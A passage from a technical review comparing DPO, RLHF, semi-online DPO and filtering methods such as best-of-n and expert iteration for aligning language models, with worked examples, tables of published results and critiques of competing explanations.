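| Log-probability, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

The explicit model did best even on familiar data, and adding a reference policy made the implicit model worse. But likelihood depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as on how the pairs are ranked. DPO started with gaps of zero and trained with a small $\beta$, so a low likelihood doesn't necessarily mean that it ranked many pairs wrongly.

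A best-of-N test avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. Each reward model picked the best of up to 25 summaries, sampled either from the starting model or from the offline DPO policy. With enough summaries to choose from, the explicit reward model's picks had the highest win rate, and the picks made using DPO's implicit reward had the lowest. Even those picks could improve on the DPO policy's average summary, so the policy ranked its own summaries better than chance.

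These results support the view that explicit reward models generalize better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* acknowledges that it didn't falsify this explanation, but considers it incomplete because it isn't obvious why two models with the same checkpoint and data would generalize differently.

Shi and colleagues found a similar difference with less data. They trained GPT-2 Large both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 SafeRLHF comparisons with separate labels for overall quality and safety. As they reduced the number of comparisons, the explicit model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, so the difference was in generalization.

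### Judging a response and writing one

Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to the generation-verification gap. A solved Sudoku, for example, takes seconds to check but much longer to produce. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems are like this, although no one has proved that $P\neq NP$, the best-known form of the claim.

In a maze, a judge only has to see whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn the right direction at every junction. Similarly, an explicit reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token according to everything that might follow it. With $\beta=1$ and no reference policy, the best policy chooses token $a$ after the text $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

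$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\,\text{starting with}\,s,a}e^{r(y)}$$

Suppose ten responses start with A and ten start with B. One of the A responses has a reward of 2 and the rest have 0, while all the B responses have a reward of 1. The exponentiated rewards sum to $e^2+9\approx16.4$ for A and $10e\approx27.2$ for B, so the best policy starts with B 62% of the time, even though the single best response starts with A. A reward model doesn't need to compute these sums because it scores whole responses.

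The matching theorem seems to rule out such an advantage, since it assumes that reward models and policies can represent the same functions. Swamy and colleagues base their hypothesis on how neural networks learn. In practice, large networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the reward model learns it from limited data, and reinforcement learning then handles the difficult step of turning it into a policy. Learning the reward first limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training has to consider all policies.

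The paper proves that RLHF gives the same result as offline training restricted to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The theorem assumes that the policy class can represent the best policy for every simple reward. It doesn't prove that real reward models are simple or that the restriction reduces the amount of data needed. The paper identifies only one practical way to impose the restriction, which is to train a reward model and then optimize a policy against it.

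### Reducing the gap between judging and writing

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model also made no clear difference, whereas a larger policy wrote better summaries. These results fit the hypothesis, though the same noisy human data might also have limited all the reward models.

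They then predicted that sampled pairs would no longer help when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, they changed the task in two ways and evaluated Pythia 1.4B on each.

| Task and measure | Offline DPO | Offline DPO, then sampled pairs | Two passes of offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% | 52.2% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% | not reported |
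| Word overlap, ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

Two-word summaries are easier to write because they need almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and labeled the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries, and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Sampled pairs added only 1.3 points.

The other test made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written summary that the model can't see. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Sampled pairs didn't help here, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

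Both predictions were correct, but rival explanations predict similar results. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely token almost every time. The 25 two-word summaries of each post therefore probably included many duplicates, which would have left little to learn from comparing the best with the worst.

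In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 summaries from the starting model, so they shared much of what normally distinguishes sampled pairs. The learned reward model also had no access to the hidden summaries, so its labels may have been inaccurate, and inaccurate labels wouldn't help under any explanation of why sampling works.

### How much does surviving these tests prove?

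Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against their hypothesis, which they describe as in some sense the best science can hope for. But a test strongly supports a hypothesis only if rival hypotheses predict a different result. The prompt test and the small reward models don't measure the complexity of the reward or the best policy, and the researchers suggest that future work examine this complexity inside the networks. They also used the hypothesis to explain most of their results after the fact, and tested new predictions only in the two modified tasks.

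In principle, varying the amount of data also tests the hypothesis. With unlimited comparisons, the data would determine the best policy and the gap should vanish. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They argue that this doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because even the full dataset may be far too small. That may be true, but then the hypothesis yields no clear prediction at any dataset size they could test. The later version of the paper, which reports a gap of about 6 points on the full dataset, omits this experiment.

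The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the results of Tang and colleagues' shuffling test. If the main benefit is that a simple judge narrows the search, the online run's labels should have helped in any order. When shuffled, they helped supervised training on the winners but barely helped IPO.

The generation-verification gap is therefore a plausible reason why a reward model can learn more from the same comparisons than a policy can. The evidence comes from one family of small models, mostly on one summarization dataset, and doesn't show that the gap explains the advantage of continually sampling from the current policy. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations or work by agents, but they did not test such tasks.

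### When a model can't represent the answer

Shi and colleagues' account of when RLHF beats DPO, and vice versa, also covers cases in which both the reward model class and the policy class are misspecified. A reward model class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true reward, and a policy class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the best policy. They assume unlimited data, exact optimization and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

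| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains the best policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Contains the true reward | Misspecified | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| Misspecified | Contains the best policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Misspecified | Misspecified, equivalent to the reward class | RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both |
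| Misspecified | Misspecified, and one class is more expressive | Either can win |

A small example shows why a misspecified policy hurts DPO more. Suppose there are three responses, with rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and the reference policy assigns them equal probability. With $\beta=1$, the best policy would produce the first one about 91% of the time, but the model can represent only the two policies below.

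| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Good response | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bad response 1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Bad response 2 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Average DPO loss | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reward minus KL penalty | 1.84 | 1.19 |

DPO selects Q because P implies a large difference between the two bad responses, even though they are equally bad. RLHF selects P because ranking bad responses wrongly matters little when the policy rarely writes them. DPO can't make this trade-off because its loss weights pairs by how often they appear in the data.

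Shi and colleagues argue that in practice the policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because a policy has to account for possible continuations at every token. This argument is similar to that of Swamy and colleagues, but it doesn't depend on limited data. Even with unlimited comparisons, a policy that can't represent the best behavior would do worse with DPO.

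However, the results for online DPO don't explain why sampling can help when it adds no new information about preferences. In the theory of Shi and colleagues, true preferences determine the labels on the new pairs, so online DPO receives information that RLHF with a fixed reward model doesn't.

The test with GPT-4o labels on Pythia's own pairs has been cited as evidence that online DPO can't improve much on offline DPO when the policy is misspecified. That claim fits the 2.0-point gap after one pass, but not the 8.4 points that sampled pairs added after offline DPO. No one has shown that Pythia 1.4B was misspecified for this task.

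### Rewards that depend on a few features

Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which a reward model needs less data than DPO even though both can represent the right answer. Each response has two tokens. The reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and the reward for the second is simple. Reward-model training can therefore search for a solution with few nonzero weights. DPO can't, because the policy's probabilities for the first token also depend on the value of the possible second tokens, which can involve all $d$ features.

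With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of the order of $d/n$. For 10,000 features, of which 5 matter, and 50,000 comparisons, these bounds are about 0.03 for the reward model and 0.2 for DPO, ignoring constants. DPO's bound falls faster as $n$ grows, so the proven difference disappears at around 2 million comparisons.

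This makes the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues more concrete, but the conditions are narrow. The reward model has to use a penalty that favors few nonzero weights, which is absent from the standard loss, and the proof fixes the second token's weights at their correct values. The theorem shows that such a case exists but does not show that human preferences resemble it.

Two 2026 papers also examine DPO as a way of learning rewards, and according to Shi and colleagues, both show that it is not an ideal estimator. Razin and colleagues' *Why is your language model a poor implicit reward model?* studies how training changes the model, and Gopalan and colleagues' *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* uses a geometric analysis.

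### The explanations compared

Several of these explanations could be true together. The table also includes mode-seeking, which Tajwar and colleagues proposed.

| Explanation | Prediction | Results for it | Results against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves | The same data helps less in a different order | Shuffling hurt IPO in Tang and colleagues' test | Shuffling hardly affected supervised training on winners; one batch of samples was enough for a gain in Swamy and colleagues' runs |
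| Sampling controls drift where data coverage is poor | A KL penalty on new samples closes the gap | Song and colleagues' penalty improved DPO | DPO with the penalty still did worse than PPO on summarization |
| Sampling and negative gradients make training mode-seeking | Sampling helps most when good responses are rare | Tajwar and colleagues' controlled tasks | The proof doesn't cover real DPO training; policies can lose variety for other reasons |
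| Redundant samples make optimization easier | More sampled prompts help more | Sampling sped up DPO in one of Tajwar and colleagues' tasks | Nearly tripling the training set added about half a point |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The gap shrinks when the data is narrow | It fell from 6.4 to 2.0 points after one pass | Sampled pairs still added 8.4 points after offline DPO |
| Explicit reward models generalize better | They rank new responses better than DPO's implicit reward | Best-of-N tests on Pythia; small-data tests on GPT-2 Large | Better ranking didn't go with better writing among Tang and colleagues' policies |
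| Judging is simpler to learn than writing | The gap disappears when judging is as hard as writing | Almost no gain on two-word summaries or ROUGE-L | Both tests have other explanations; the effect of shuffling on IPO doesn't fit |
| The policy can't represent the best behavior | RLHF wins if the reward model is good enough, even with unlimited data | Shi and colleagues' tests with half of GPT-2 Large frozen | No direct evidence that fully trained language models have this limit |

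## How recent must the samples be?

Online training is slow mainly because the model has to keep generating responses, so it would help if slightly old responses worked just as well. Earlier experiments suggested they might. In Tang and colleagues' test, only larger amounts of shuffling visibly hurt IPO, and Tajwar and colleagues found that large batches of samples slowed learning mostly when good responses were rare. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied the age of the samples directly on an 8-billion-parameter model. New responses from a model up to 100 updates old worked about as well as current ones on mathematics, but the same interval made training unstable on open-ended chat.

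### One loop from offline to online

Offline, semi-online and online DPO can all run on the same loop, which uses two copies of the model. One copy, the policy, is trained, and the other, the generator, produces the responses.

1. Copy the starting model's parameters into both the policy and the generator.
2. Take a batch of prompts and have the generator write several responses to each.
3. Score the responses with a reward model or verifier, and choose one good and one bad response per prompt.
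4. Update the policy once with the DPO loss on these pairs.
5. If $s$ updates have passed since the last refresh, copy the policy's parameters into the generator. Some versions also copy them into the reference policy.
6. Return to step 2.

Online training is the case $s=1$, and offline training is the case $s=\infty$, where the starting model can generate every response in advance. For values in between, the responses are $(s-1)/2$ updates old on average, which is 4.5 updates for $s=10$ and 49.5 for $s=100$.

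Some papers use "semi-online" differently. *SoPo* (2024), which trains a model to generate human motion from text, uses it for pairs in which the preferred example comes from a fixed dataset and the rejected one from the current model.

### Training in rounds

Iterative DPO is semi-online training with a long interval, typically a full pass over the prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues cite several papers from 2023 and 2024 in which it did much better than offline DPO. By their account, *BPO* (2024) compared it with fully online DPO and found that semi-online training could outperform online training when it refreshed the reference policy more often. The comparison covered only tasks without verifiable answers, and *BPO* kept online training stable by combining several sets of LoRA weights into the reference policy.

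The first rounds usually bring the largest gains. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment from *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, the first of three rounds of on-policy DPO produced more than half of the total improvement. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, report a similar slowdown for iterative training on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model's samples covered 37% of the problems in the first round, then 47%, 53%, 56% and 56%. They attribute the plateau to problems so hard that the model almost never samples a correct solution. Even the most recent samples can't produce a useful pair for such a problem.

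### Intervals of 10 and 100 on mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they selected 261,440 problems with known answers from NuminaMath, a public collection, and set some aside for testing. The program Math-Verify compared each final answer with the known one. Each DPO pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one, and they skipped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy over 50 solutions to each test problem.

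| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, online | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Semi-online training that refreshed the generator every 100 updates gained as much over offline training as fully online training did, about 5 points on Math500. The differences between the online and semi-online runs are too small to rank them, because the reported error estimates cover repeated attempts at the test but not repeated training runs.

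The researchers also tried to get more out of each batch. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one made no substantial difference, nor did combining this loss with GRPO's. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response, which prevented displacement in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, didn't help either, likely because the chosen responses had not lost much probability without it.

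### Intervals of 5 and 10 on chat

For open-ended tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored the responses with Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, and trained with DPO for 1,500 updates on the best and worst response to each prompt. They then chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 other prompts. They adjusted for length because the reward model favors long responses.

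Two versions of GPT-4 judged the final models. The paper's table appears to have two column headings swapped, so the column order below follows the error formats and a second table that repeats some of the scores. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
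| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, online | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The gap between offline and online DPO is much larger here than on mathematics, at 12 to 30 points. Semi-online DPO closed most of it, except that the run with $s=10$ scored about 7 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. The 95% confidence intervals for those two scores don't overlap. The other judge scored the two runs almost equally on the same benchmark, so the difference may be due more to the judge than to the value of $s$.

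This comparison is evidence about why sampling helps when it adds no new information about preferences. The offline, semi-online and online DPO runs used the same prompts, the same fixed reward model and the same listed settings, including a reference policy that never changed. The starting model also generated the offline responses, so the gap can't be due to their coming from a different model. However, 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each amount to 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. If the offline run reused one set of responses on every pass, the online run's data was far more varied as well as more recent, and the variety could explain the gap. Tang and colleagues' shuffling test rules out that explanation for IPO, but this experiment doesn't rule it out for DPO.

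### Why 100 updates was too long for chat

Lanchantin and colleagues found $s=100$ too unstable on WildChat with the settings they used there. They did not isolate the cause, but the chat runs differed from the mathematics runs in several ways.

| | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the prompts used in 100 updates | About 2% | About 320% |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
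| Limit on gradient size | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference policy | Refreshed with the generator | Fixed |

An interval of 100 therefore meant about three passes over the chat prompts before the generator changed, whereas nearly every mathematics problem in the interval was new. The smaller $\beta$ also let the policy move further, since the log-ratios of a pair must differ ten times as much to reach the same DPO loss. A policy that moves that far may assign very little probability to the generator's responses, which makes the squeezing effect more likely.

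The optimizer is another possible cause. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$. For a gradient with a steady size of $10^{-6}$, Adam takes 99% of a full step when $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ but only about 1% when $\epsilon=10^{-4}$. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO diverge suddenly and found that a larger $\epsilon$ made this less common. They suggest that a small $\epsilon$ leads to noisy updates where the loss is nearly flat. A larger $\epsilon$ slows training, but a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can make up for that.

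### Refreshing the reference policy

A developer who refreshes the generator also has to decide whether to refresh the reference policy, and this changes what DPO does. The weight on each pair is $\sigma\big(-\beta(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l))\big)$. If both copies are refreshed at every update, the log-ratios are always zero when the update begins, so the weight is always one half:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)$$

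DPO then raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other with equal weight, and $\beta$ only sets the size of the step. The version of GRPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. For a group of one correct and one incorrect solution, it gives weights of +0.5 and −0.5, so its reward term pushes the model in the same direction as DPO. This makes it less surprising that online DPO and GRPO scored similarly on mathematics.

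Refreshing the reference kept the mathematics runs stable. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed during online DPO, responses collapsed to very short lengths and the reward on validation problems fell. In stable runs, responses gradually became longer. At the start of training, most of the model's solutions were either very short or very long, and the shorter solutions were more likely to be correct. The researchers think this split contributed to the collapse. It is unclear why a fixed reference made the collapse worse, since DPO should then push hardest on pairs that go against the model's drift so far.

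A fixed reference can also slow learning. With $\beta=0.1$, once the log-ratios of a pair differ by 50, the pair's weight is only 0.7%. Refreshing the reference returns it to 50%. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane tested this on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with mathematics pairs from its own samples, refreshing the reference but not the responses. The best accuracy was 50% with a fixed reference, 68% when they refreshed it every 2,000 steps, 71% every 1,000 or 500 steps, and 73% every 200 steps.

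Accuracy here appears to mean how often the model gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. Tang and colleagues found that ranking responses better didn't correlate with generating better ones, so this result may not carry over to solving problems. But it does complicate the mathematics results above, because the offline run kept its original reference while the semi-online and online DPO runs refreshed theirs. Some of the 5-point gap could therefore come from the reference rather than the samples. The chat results don't have this problem because no run refreshed its reference.

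### What the policy loses without a fixed reference

A fixed reference limits total drift, but a refreshed one limits only the drift since the last refresh. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives what this does over $N$ stages of training, each starting with a new reference:

$$\pi_N(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^N r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

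If the reward $r_t$ is the same in every stage, the result after $N$ stages is the same as after one stage with $\beta$ divided by $N$. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1, and $\beta=0.1$. After one stage, the better response is 2.7 times as likely. After ten, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The formula assumes that every stage reaches its exact optimum. A short interval doesn't allow that, but the penalty still weakens in the same way.

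Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze what happens when both the samples and the reference depend on the latest policy. Written with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, their model of repeated IPO is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\exp\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\mu_t)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a complete refresh every round. The responses are sampled from $\mu_t$, a mixture with weight $\lambda$ on the current policy and the rest on a fixed source.

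If people's preferences are circular, the policy can keep cycling between responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. The policy that gives all three equal probability is unstable when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

Preferences of 70% give $a=0.2$. With $\beta=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.9$, if every response comes from the current policy, the left side is 1.14 and the policy oscillates. If half of the responses come from the fixed source, the left side is 0.89 and the policy settles near equal probabilities. With a complete refresh every round, any amount of on-policy sampling causes oscillation.

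When preferences have a clear and consistent order, a complete refresh instead drives the policy toward always giving the top response. Keeping part of the original reference prevents total collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated if $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ is large.

Chen and colleagues simulated these updates on about 5,000 sets of four responses, using human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. Refreshing more and sampling more on-policy increased both oscillation and concentration, as predicted. But only 118 of the sets had circular preferences, and these arose because the researchers compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness for one pair and coherence for another. They did not train a language model, and they ran each simulated round to its optimum.

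In some experiments on language models, changes also build up across rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran repeated cycles of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found that personality traits grew stronger when each cycle started from the previous cycle's model, but not when each cycle started from the initial model. In both cases, the reference was the model that the cycle started from. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if errors from noisy labels distort the policy in one round and that policy becomes the next reference, the next round preserves the errors instead of correcting them.

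### What generating in parallel saves

Semi-online training with this loop generates as many responses as online training, so it doesn't reduce the number of operations. It saves time because the trainer and the generator don't have to wait for each other at every update.

Suppose one group of GPUs takes 50 seconds to generate and score a batch, and another takes 30 seconds to update the policy. Online training must finish one step before starting the other, so each update takes 80 seconds. With $s=10$, the first group can start on the next batch while the second trains the policy on the previous one. Ten updates take $10\times50+30=530$ seconds, or 53 seconds each. With $s=100$, the average is 50.3 seconds. On a fixed set of GPUs, an interval of 10 therefore gives nearly all of the time saving.

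Longer intervals help more when extra GPUs are available for generation. The parameters don't change during an interval, so separate machines can answer all of its prompts at once. One very long response also causes less delay, because the other machines can keep working. Lanchantin and colleagues describe these advantages but do not measure the speed-up. In most runs, they used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation.

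### Does a safe interval carry over to other tasks?

The results on mathematics and chat suggest that no single interval suits every task, since an interval of 100 updates worked on one and not on the other. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested only one starting model and two semi-online intervals per task. When they trained models on both tasks together, Math500 accuracy reached 57.3%, whereas training on chat alone lowered it to 35.0%. But all of the mixed runs used online DPO, so they provide no evidence about longer intervals.

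How recent the samples must be also depends on the loss. In Arnal and colleagues' policy-gradient runs on mathematics, whether training stayed stable at an interval of 250 updates depended on how the method weighted successful and failed old samples. Lanchantin and colleagues did not try semi-online GRPO because they considered its theory unclear for old samples.

Semi-online DPO has spread to other fields, though most of this work doesn't test the sampling interval. In *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to train ProteinMPNN, a model that proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated eight sequences per shape, other programs predicted their properties, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs for 600 updates. Separating these steps was useful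 because predicting a protein's structure takes a lot of computation.

One version of the model raised the predicted solubility score from 0.72 to 0.88 on test shapes, while its sequences matched the target shapes about as well as before. But the same program predicted solubility in training and testing, and Hou and colleagues did no laboratory tests. They justify the semi-online design by citing the results on mathematics and chat, and do not compare it with online training or other refresh intervals. In a smaller experiment, they used a simpler method that combined two objectives into one score, and predicted structural quality began to fall in the sixth round despite regular refreshing.

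*SVSR* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images and text. At scheduled intervals, the current policy writes new solutions, and a stronger model judges both the answers and the policy's checks of its own work.

Agents could benefit most from longer intervals because a single attempt at a task can take many steps, and the policy could keep training while those attempts finish. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this use but tested only single responses. But an agent's early actions determine what it sees later, so even a small change in the policy could make old attempts unrepresentative, and an interval that works for mathematics may be too long for agents.

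A resampling interval measured in updates also transfers poorly from one task to another, because the same number of updates can move a policy a little or a lot. The KL divergence between the policy and the model that generated its samples would be easier to compare across learning rates, batch sizes and values of $\beta$.

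## When has training on filtered samples matched reinforcement learning?

Filtering methods train only on the best of the policy's samples. They have no negative gradient to make other responses less likely, so researchers can use them to test on-policy sampling separately. On mathematics problems with a verifier, filtering has come within a point of GRPO. It has done worse when a learned reward model picked the responses or when all the responses came from the starting model.

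### One loop with several names

Best-of-n sampling, RAFT, ReST and expert iteration all use some or all of these steps:

1. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt.
2. Score them with a reward model or verifier.
3. Keep the best response to each prompt, or every correct one.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the responses that remain.
5. Sample again from the new policy and repeat.

Best-of-n sampling stops after step 3 and gives the user the best response, so it involves no training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning often runs the loop once, while RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and ReST repeat it. *RAFT* (2023) describes its method as learning from one best-of-n policy after another. ReST-EM, a later version of ReST, keeps the responses that pass a yes-or-no check. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) derives ReST-EM from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps.

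Expert iteration is older than these. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a program learned the board game Hex by searching through possible moves and training a neural network to imitate the results. The improved network then guided the next search. With language models, the search is usually replaced by sampling many responses and picking the best.

### How far best-of-n can move a policy

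Suppose we rank every possible response by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a response at rank $u$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then

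$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It also shows that best-of-n beats a single sample from the reference policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as judged by the reward used to select the responses.

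| Samples, $n$ | Largest possible KL divergence, in nats | Largest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice, but otherwise it can give a value that is far too high. If a policy has only two equally likely responses and one is better, the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$, however many samples one takes. If a verifier only marks answers right or wrong and the policy is right with probability $P$, keeping a random correct answer gives a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/P)$, which is 1.39 for a success rate of 25%.

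The bound applies to the selected responses, not to a model trained on them. If training imitated the selection perfectly, two rounds of best-of-4 would equal one round of best-of-16, and three rounds would equal best-of-64. In practice imitation is imperfect, and ordinary supervised training has no KL penalty, so a policy trained on filtered samples can drift further than the bound suggests.

### Two correct answers out of eight

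Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. Filtering trains on those two with a weight of 1 and ignores the other six. A policy-gradient method that subtracts the mean reward, 0.25, gives each correct answer a weight of +0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.25.

These weights differ by a constant 0.25, which doesn't affect the average direction of an on-policy update. So if filtering keeps all the correct answers and makes only one update per batch, it moves the policy in the same average direction as the policy gradient. But individual updates can be very different, as the table shows for other numbers of correct answers.

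| Correct answers out of eight | Filtering, total weight on correct answers | Mean baseline, total weight on correct answers | Mean baseline, total weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering gives the most weight to problems that the policy already solves. Most of this extra weight cancels out on average when the samples are fresh, but not when the policy is updated many times on a fixed set of samples, so easy problems then dominate training.

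Sampling noise can also reduce variety. Suppose a policy has two equally good solutions, A and B, and all eight of its answers are correct, five using A and three using B. Training on the filtered answers makes A more likely, so the next batch will probably contain even more of it. Reinforcement learning with a mean baseline makes no update here, because all eight answers receive the same reward.

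Filtering takes less compute than the policy gradient. When two of eight answers are correct, filtering needs $28NT$ operations and the policy gradient needs $64NT$, using the same operation counts as the comparison of PPO and DPO. These figures assume that the verifier takes little compute and that there is no KL penalty. The saving in time is smaller because generation is slow, and it shrinks as more answers become correct.

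### Early comparisons with PPO

Filtering first did well against PPO when it was used only to choose answers, not to train on them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to imitate people answering questions with a text-based web browser. Human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained further with PPO against a reward model, raters preferred its new answers to the ordinary ones 58% of the time.

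Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Best-of-64 used far more compute per question and could compare answers based on many different websites. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on PPO's answers.

Training on the selected answers was harder. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on LLaMA 7B using a reward model fitted to 10,000 human comparisons. Human raters compared each method's responses with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

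| Method | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 44.3% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 50.7% |
| PPO | 55.1% |

Expert iteration, which trained on best-of-$n$ responses, raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, less than the margin of error, while best-of-$n$ sampling itself raised it by 6.4. Best-of-16 already reached 51%, and increasing $n$ to 1,024 didn't improve on that. The win rates may partly reflect length, because the raters preferred longer responses and both PPO and best-of-16 produced much longer ones than the starting model.

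Expert iteration did better on mathematics. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with PPO on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They used two sets of grade-school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and rewarded correct final answers. Each cell gives accuracy for the smaller model, then the larger one.

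| Task and starting point | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after training on written solutions | 41%, 48% | 48%, 53% | 44%, 51% |
| GSM8K, without that training | 5%, 3% | 31%, 40% | 32%, 41% |
| SVAMP, without that training | 6%, 5% | 58%, 69% | 44%, 51% |

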